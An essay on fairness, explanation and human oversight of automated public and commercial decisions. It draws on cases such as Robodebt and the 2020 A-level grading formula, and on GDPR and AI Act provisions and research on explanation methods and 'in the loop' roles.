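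Whether people consider an automated decision fair may depend on the kind of decision. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee gave participants descriptions of identical management decisions and attributed them either to a person or to an algorithm. Participants considered the two equally fair for tasks such as scheduling shifts, but considered the algorithm less fair for hiring and evaluating staff. Since the decisions were the same, this difference came from beliefs about who is suited to the task.

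The style of an explanation can also change people's judgment of the same decision. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared several styles and found no single best one. When participants saw more than one style, they judged explanations based on a similar past case as less just than the others.

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020), workers on an online labour platform read about an algorithm that decided whether workers received a valuable qualification. They rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than the effect of learning that it was strongly biased against particular groups.

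All four studies relied at least partly on invented scenarios, and people who have lost their rent money may react differently. Perceived fairness also seems a poor measure of whether a system works well, because a good explanation might lower it. If the woman in the Robodebt example had received a letter saying that the department assumed she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight of her unemployment, she would rightly have thought the decision less fair. An agency that chose its letters by satisfaction ratings could end up removing the sentence that reveals the mistake.

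### Who bears the burden of challenge

Robodebt moved the work of investigating from the state to the claimant. Carney draws on research into "administrative burden", the effort and stress of learning about a public programme and complying with its demands. This burden tends to fall harder on people with less money, education and confidence in dealing with officials. Carney notes that researchers have shown this effect in Australian social security but not yet in access to appeals. If it also occurs there, the people a faulty system harms most will be the least likely to expose it.

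The agency also has an advantage because it deals with many cases while each claimant has only one. It can concede a strong claim, as the department tried to do in the first Federal Court case, and continue with the other cases. Disclosing more to individuals does not remove this advantage, and relying on such disclosure risks what Edwards and Veale call the transparency fallacy.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended system-wide measures, including publishing important first-level tribunal decisions, letting independent experts examine the rules behind automated decisions, and giving a public body the power to audit them. Carney tests Australia's reforms by imagining a new scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. He concludes that individuals would now have adequate ways to correct their own cases, but that the reforms neglect harm to groups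 and would leave the workings of such a scheme secret. The courts ended Robodebt on a point of law, so they might not have stopped a lawful scheme that was merely inaccurate.

People harmed as a group can oppose the harm more easily if they can recognise one another. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to set A-level grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The formula lowered nearly 40% of teachers' assessments. The students received their results on the same day, protested together and had their teachers' grades restored within four days. Drake and colleagues point out that the formula did not involve AI, although the students protested against "the algorithm".

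Robodebt's recipients opened their letters alone and at different times, and many believed they had made a mistake. Dutch parents could not compare risk scores by nationality. In such cases an outside body has to look for the pattern, as the Dutch data protection authority did for the benefits model. Civil society groups can do this too, as they did in the lawsuit against SyRI, but they need enough information about the system to begin.

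### The cost of review for small bodies

Article 26 of the AI Act requires small towns and ministries alike to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems. Some of the oversight work grows with the number of cases. Suppose a town uses software to help make 4,000 benefit decisions a year. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each takes 667 hours, or about two-fifths of a full-time post. If the town instead reviews decisions only when claimants ask, and 3% of them do, it needs 60 hours at half an hour per review.

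Other costs hardly depend on the size of the agency. If a proper test of whether reviewers catch the software's errors costs €50,000, it adds €12.50 to each of the town's 4,000 decisions in the first year, but only five cents per decision for a national agency that makes a million. The town therefore has a stronger reason to skip the test and rely on a caseworker's signature, which costs almost nothing and provides little protection.

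Exempting small public bodies would leave their residents with fewer protections than people in a large city, although a wrongly stopped benefit does the same harm in either place. The national government could pay for one test of a product and publish the result. Each town would still have to check its own staff, because a central test cannot show whether a caseworker has time to read the files.

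## Whether shared terminology settles the disputes

Shared definitions would help with some of the disputes about transparency and oversight, but many of the disputes concern money, effort and power, and people can disagree about those even when they define their terms the same way. Several researchers have proposed common definitions because people in different fields can understand the same term differently. For example, a town that relies on a caseworker's signature can say that it has a "human in the loop". A software engineer might take this to mean that the caseworker's answers help to train the system, a lawyer might conclude that the decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and a psychologist might picture someone watching a screen.

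### Different meanings in different fields

Yeung and Weller (2018), in *How is ‘transparency’ understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, compared the vocabularies of their two fields. They report that in machine learning, transparency increasingly means "the ability to inspect the inner details of a system", for example by reading all its code. Interpretability means "intelligibility to an individual so she can understand why a particular output was generated". A system can be transparent in this sense without being interpretable, as when a bank publishes the code of a neural network.

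Lawyers connect transparency with the rule of law. A state must publish its laws so that people can know them in advance, and an authority must be able to show that its decisions have a lawful basis. Lawyers also separate information from reasons, a distinction that Yeung and Weller take from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. "It is 4 pm" is information, whereas a reason explains why something is so. "You scored 53 points" would be information, and "we refused you because you missed a payment" would give a reason. Whether the bank was allowed to refuse on that ground is a question of justification. Yeung and Weller admit that their comparison involves "sweeping generalisations", so it is a guide to common misunderstandings, not a survey of usage.

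Computer scientists do not agree among themselves either. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) adopts a widely cited definition of interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". That definition alone makes it hard to tell interpretability from explainability. The paper distinguishes the two by treating interpretability as a property of the model and explanation as something one party gives to a particular recipient.

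Social scientists have concluded that a good explanation is "selective", meaning that it names only a few relevant causes. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's address, income and missed payment, but the bank tells her only about the missed payment. Readers from different fields could all understand this explanation and still judge it by different standards. A social scientist might approve of its brevity, a computer scientist might call it unfaithful to the model because it omits her address and income, and a lawyer might object that the address could have supported a discrimination claim.

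Górski describes research in which lawyers received texts that highlighted the passages most important to a classification program. Lawyers are used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument, and in the case of tax law, they found the output of the technical methods completely unlike this material.

"Human in the loop" has several meanings, according to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026). Computer scientists use it both for a person who labels the examples a learning system is least sure about and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In EU law, people often equate human oversight with the presence of a human somewhere in the decision. The phrase has an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, where it bears on whether a use of force is lawful.

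### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define the terms by a person's causal role in the decision instead of relying on the image of a loop. A person is in the loop, and has a constitutive role, if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, and has a corrective role, if the process produces a decision by default but they could prevent or change it. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

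Suppose a bank's software sends refusals only after a clerk confirms them, so they stop when the clerk goes to lunch. The bank then changes the software to send refusals after an hour unless the clerk objects, and now they continue during lunch. On an older scale that ranks automated systems by how much authority the machine has, this change is one more step up. Baum and Laux argue that it gives the clerk a different kind of role. A compulsory sign-off always holds back a refusal until the clerk gives it, even if the clerk never looks at the file.

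They then divide the corrective role by timing. The table applies their categories to a recruiter who uses a hiring tool.

| Role | What the recruiter does | Effect on the current applicants |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must approve every rejection before the tool sends it | No rejection without the recruiter |
| On the loop, synchronous | Can stop rejections during a two-day delay | Can change individual results |
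| On the loop, asynchronous | Studies last month's rejections and adjusts the settings | None; later applicants may benefit |
| On the loop, anticipatory | Sets limits in advance, such as a ban on rejecting people for career breaks, and revises them after seeing results | Limits what the tool can do, without a look at any one case |

The second role differs from the third in whether the recruiter can act before a result takes effect, however long that takes. A weekly check counts as synchronous if the letters go out only afterwards. Anticipatory control suits systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene. For example, a driver cannot correct an emergency braking system during the half-second it acts, but may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand.

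These distinctions let an employer tell its software company exactly what it needs, but they do not cover the GDPR's right to human intervention very well. When a reviewer reinstates a rejected applicant who complained, the decision has already taken effect, so the role is not synchronous. It is also not asynchronous in Baum and Laux's sense, because the reviewer changes the applicant's result but not the tool's future behaviour. One could call the review a new process in which the reviewer is a gate, but then the classification depends on where one process ends and the next begins.

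Baum and Laux accept that the categories depend on how one delimits the process, and this matters most in contested cases. Suppose a tool ranks a thousand applicants and a recruiter reads fifty of the applications. The recruiter is a gate if the process is filling the post, since nobody gets the job unless the recruiter chooses them. But if the process is rejecting applicants, 950 rejections happen without any contribution from the recruiter. The employer and a rejected applicant could therefore both apply the definitions correctly and reach opposite answers. An insurer that automates clear claims and sends doubtful ones to staff fits neither definition unless someone splits its work into two processes, because some claims go through without staff and others can't.

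### Oversight as a standard

In this scheme, "in the loop" and "on the loop" only describe a person's position. Human oversight is a corrective role in which the person must be "systematically prepared" to monitor a system and intervene, and must be in a position to do both, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A clerk who approves 300 refusals a day without reading them is therefore in the loop but does not provide human oversight.

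Baum and Laux infer that Article 14 of the AI Act, properly implemented, may protect people better than the human presence that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. They read the wording correctly, but regulators and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal have required much more than presence under Article 22, and Article 14 does not give a rejected applicant anyone to contact.

Baum and Laux's definitions also conflict with the AI Act in one place. Article 14(5) forbids deployers to act on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it. Under these definitions both people are gates, because their confirmation is a necessary step in the process, which an overseer's role never is. The strictest rule in the Act's article on human oversight would therefore not be about oversight. Baum and Laux say they do not aim to define the Act's terms, but a lawyer who adopted their vocabulary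 would have to translate this provision each time it came up.

The same person often has to hold both roles. A small town may have one caseworker who approves benefit decisions and is also supposed to notice when the software goes wrong. Baum and Laux warn that this person loses critical distance, and suggest that someone elsewhere in the organisation should review the overall pattern of results.

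Baum and Laux also distinguish judgments people form independently from judgments that depend on the system. Their example is an intensive care doctor who has used warning software for so long that its predictions have shaped the doctor's own sense of which patients are in danger. Such a doctor may override the software and still share its blind spots. The distinction gives lawyers a precise way to ask whether a second opinion is independent, though they leave measuring how dependent someone has become to later research.

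### Matching legal duties to explanation methods

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues tried to connect the two vocabularies without merging them. They listed five properties that computer scientists want explanations to have and five that European law requires, then worked out how the lists relate.

All five technical properties can be measured. Suppose a bank explains a complex model with a short rule and tests the rule on 1,000 applications. If the rule and the model agree on 940 of them, the rule's fidelity is 0.94. If they agree on 485 of 500 men and 455 of 500 women, fidelity is 0.97 for men and 0.91 for women, so the explanation lacks homogeneity and misleads women three times as often as men. Accuracy compares the rule with the true outcomes, such as who repaid, instead of with the model. Robustness has the same meaning as in Sovrano and colleagues' work, and complexity can be measured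 by simply counting the rule's conditions.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues think the legal properties cannot be measured, because each depends on the situation. The table pairs these properties with the technical ones and adds the questions a lawyer still has to answer.

| Legal property | Technical properties that bear on it | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Normativity: the content that the applicable law demands | None directly; it guides the choice of method | Which laws apply, and how much detail do they require? |
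| Purposefulness: serving the aims of that law | None directly; it guides the choice of method | Can the person do what the law intends, such as contest the result? |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy, fidelity, robustness, homogeneity | How much error is acceptable? |
| Intelligibility | Complexity | Does this reader understand it? |
| Accessibility | None; it depends on how the organisation provides the explanation | Can people find it without help? |

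The proposed process has three steps. An organisation first uses the aims of the law to choose an explanation method. It then builds the explanation, balancing technical properties against truthfulness, intelligibility and accessibility. Finally, it checks the result against the law again and starts over if something is missing.

The bank's lawyer can now ask an engineer for the fidelity of the rule in each group, which is far more useful than asking for "a truthful explanation". But the mapping does not determine whether 0.94 is high enough. At that level, 60 people in 1,000 receive an explanation that does not fit the decision about them, and somebody has to decide whether the law tolerates this. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) has the same limit. It proposes a score for how well a system's explanations cover a list of topics, and the score rose in tests when researchers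 added explanation software to an opaque model. The paper recommends using the score to check legal compliance only once the law has fixed the list. The same bank would score differently against a list of the main factors in a decision than against a list of every factor.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also mention "fair-washing", in which an organisation produces explanations that look fairer than the model behind them. The organisation does this despite knowing what "truthful" means.

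### Explanation Cards

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, address misunderstanding more directly. They would require whoever supplies an explanation to attach a card stating in plain language which conclusions readers can and cannot draw from the explanation.

The credit formula used earlier shows the need. The applicant had 53 points, needed 60, and learned that another €700 of monthly income would have got her the loan. Suppose she finds a job that pays €700 more a month, moves to another city for it and applies again. Her two years at the old address no longer count, so she now has 20 + 0 + 35 − 15 = 40 points, and the bank refuses her again. The explanation was true, but it held only if the rest of her application stayed the same.

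Günther and colleagues define a counterfactual as stable if the model still approves everyone within some range around the suggested values. If f(x) is the score of a person with the data x and t is the cut-off, there must be lower and upper limits around the suggested point such that f(x) ≥ t for every x between them. The €700 counterfactual is not stable, because it gives her exactly 60 points and a slightly lower income would undo it. With €1,000 more she would have 63 points. A card could then guarantee her the loan as long as her income stayed above €3,500, she kept her address and she missed no further payments.

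A counterfactual provably gives no reliable information about a model if it is unstable around both the applicant's current values and the suggested ones. The applicant cannot tell whether this is true of the counterfactual she received, but the bank can compute it.

The sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises a refused applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account, that housing makes no difference, and that a new job or another dependant could change the result. The card also says that similar applicants younger than 26.5 get the same refusal and advice. This suggests that the model treats older people differently. A bare counterfactual would not have shown this, and an applicant could use it to ask about age discrimination.

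The second card is for a doctor who uses SHAP, the attribution method, to check a prediction of heart disease. In one example, the predicted risk falls as a patient ages, although a doctor would expect it to rise because a chart shows the contribution of age rising among older patients. The risk falls because the contributions of other facts, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change with age. The card adds two lines that show the largest and smallest change in the prediction among the 50 most similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to rely on the chart.

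Günther and colleagues believe the cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act and give deployers material for explanations under Article 86, but they have not yet tested the cards on readers. The loan card is easy to follow. The SHAP card is more technical, as Günther and colleagues concede, and it adds lines to a type of chart that had already confused several data protection experts in State and colleagues' study. The cards shift work from the reader to the provider, which seems fair because only the provider has the model. But a card does not show whether the bank was entitled to use someone's address, and the bank still chooses which counterfactual goes on it.

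### Interviews with fourteen experts

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design from European universities and public institutions. Each expert sorted 40 cards that named ways of explaining or contesting decisions. The experts also discussed French welfare software that flags suspected fraud, first from a claimant's viewpoint and then from the agency's. Finally, they explored a map of citations between research papers on explaining and contesting decisions.

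The experts often put the explanation cards into a single group with a title such as "transparency". They divided the cards on contesting decisions in many more ways, including appeals, auditing, correction of data and control. Some had never seen the word "contestability", which design researchers often use, and one said they would use "redress" instead. Another said that "the different disciplines are not talking to each other", and several noticed that the map had few links between legal papers and papers on design and ethics.

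Based on the interviews, Schmude and colleagues distinguish descriptive explainability, which concerns how a system works, from normative explainability, which concerns the reasons for its decisions and for using it at all. This closely matches the lawyers' distinction between explanation and justification. Schmude and colleagues also distinguish individual from collective challenges, and challenges in court from those made outside it, such as through mediation or an ombudsperson.

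The sample came partly from the researchers' own networks, so it cannot show how common these views are among lawyers or engineers. The interviews are more useful for identifying problems that the experts did not blame on vocabulary. They thought that neither explanation nor contestation would help much if an agency had designed its software to punish claimants, or if it mainly selected vulnerable people for checks. One predicted that institutions that provided both properly would be "submerged by requests". An official who fears many appeals and a claimant who wants to make one may therefore disagree even if they understand the terms in the same way.

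### The argument for shared terms

Common definitions would end disagreements about automated decisions only if people disagree solely because they attach different meanings to the same words. The case for a common vocabulary depends on this being true.

The first premise is partly true, since people in the debate on the right to explanation did use "explanation" both for an account of a system and for an account of one decision. But the disagreement about Article 15 of the GDPR continued after Wachter and her co-authors had distinguished the two meanings. In the Uber appeal, much of the argument was about a question of fact, whether the risk team in Kraków had really examined the drivers' cases.

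The second premise requires people to accept a definition and to apply it in the same way. Nobody is bound by Baum and Laux's definitions, and the hiring example shows that two people can apply them faithfully and still disagree. A court can impose a meaning without waiting for lawyers and computer scientists to agree. The Court of Justice largely ended an eight-year dispute when it ruled in C-203/22 that people can demand an explanation of the result, but it left open how many counterfactuals a bank must give.

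A common vocabulary probably helps most where the parties want to cooperate, as when an employer orders hiring software and both it and the vendor want the recruiter to be able to stop a rejection in time. It is harder for a common vocabulary to help when opposing parties dispute what a word means.

### What definitions settle

British legislators have already defined "solely" as the argument recommends, by writing the test of meaningful human involvement into the law. The definition does not settle how carefully the clerk with 300 scores a day has to read. If each file needed ten minutes, a day's files would take 50 hours, and the lender would need more than six clerks instead of one. The lender and its customers could agree on every word of the definition and still disagree about whether the lender must hire the extra clerks. If it did hire them, it would pass some of the cost on to borrowers,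 including those who would have preferred a quick automated answer.

European law uses "meaningful" separately for information and for human involvement. For information, the Court's ruling settles that a formula nobody can follow is not enough. A definition could also settle who the standard reader is. Selbst and Powles would ask whether the information means something to the person concerned, while Sovrano and colleagues point out that legal explanations need not be fully personalised and may address an "average" customer. The choice affects a bank's costs, because it can write for the average customer once but would need staff to explain a refusal to someone who reads poorly. Even an agreed standard would not reveal a false explanation that reads well, which a regulator has to run the model to detect.

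Defining "effective" does the least to settle the disputes. If effective oversight must reduce risk, then the caseworker whose review raised errors from 500 to 775 was not effective, and no lawyer or engineer would dispute that. The agency then knows what to measure, but the experiments on oversight show that many reviewers would fail, and renaming their role does not improve their performance. The required size of the improvement is also unsettled. When a second caseworker had to agree to each change, errors fell from 500 to 444, or by 11%. Baum and Laux require a "substantial" reduction of risk, but admit that it is difficult to say how much that is without an agreed measure of "safe enough". Even with a definition, a small town would have to find the money for a test, and a market surveillance authority would have to ask for the results.

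The definition of "decision" matters much more, because it determines who owes the duties. Baum and Laux use the word for any output of the process and expressly leave its meaning in Article 22 to legal interpretation. By treating a credit score as a decision, the SCHUFA ruling placed duties on an agency that had insisted it made no decisions. The company and the applicant probably had not merely misunderstood each other, since each preferred the meaning that put the work on someone else. In such cases, the first premise has the causation backwards, because the conflict of interests produces the two meanings. The ruling settled that a score can be a decision, but the parties can still argue about whether a particular bank "draws strongly" on it, and they will need the bank's records to do so.

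### Why legislators leave terms open

Some vagueness in these laws is deliberate. The EU's expert group on AI made explainability one of its requirements for trustworthy AI, and a member told Schmude and colleagues that "we put as principle something that wasn't really possible 100%". The group wanted the requirement on record because people need explanations to contest decisions.

One argument for open terms is that legislators cannot foresee every system. The same article of the AI Act has to fit a hiring tool, an exam grader and a border control system. A precise rule that suits the hiring tool may be useless for the others, and it may be out of date before a case reaches court. Precise rules are also easier to evade. If the law required five minutes per file, a clerk could open each file and wait without reading it. Under New York City's narrow definition of a hiring tool, an employer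 can stay outside the law by giving the score a little less weight than the interview. An open term such as "meaningful" lets a court judge the substance of such arrangements.

English administrative law has long used open terms. A court can annul a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable decision-maker would have reached it, and no statute lists such decisions in advance. This works because officials can consult a large body of case law. Courts have decided only a handful of cases on automated decisions, so officials have little guidance on what "effective" oversight means.

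The reply is that, in practice, the organisation using the system interprets an open term first, and its reading stands until somebody challenges it, which takes money, time and evidence. In C-203/22, more than five years passed between the first court finding in the customer's favour and the ruling that explained what the company owed her. The company could treat the delay as a business expense. Some of the experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed feared that organisations would follow the letter of the AI Act but miss its purpose. One recalled lawyers debating whether an application was high-risk in a way that the drafters had never intended.

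This reply is a strong argument against leaving everything to litigation, but it does not show that precise terms favour weaker parties. Large companies are also better represented in the places where precise terms are written, such as standards committees and legislative consultations. California narrowed its definition of automated technology after businesses objected. Open terms have sometimes helped the weaker side. The Court of Justice could bring credit agencies under Article 22 because the GDPR does not define "decision", and an exact definition from 2016 might well have left them out.

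Legislators can also leave a term open and publish examples that they update, as British ministers may now do for "meaningful involvement". A simpler way to correct the imbalance is to keep the term as it is and decide who must prove that the requirement is met. Uber lost the Amsterdam appeal because of the burden of proof, although nobody had defined exactly how much involvement would have been enough.
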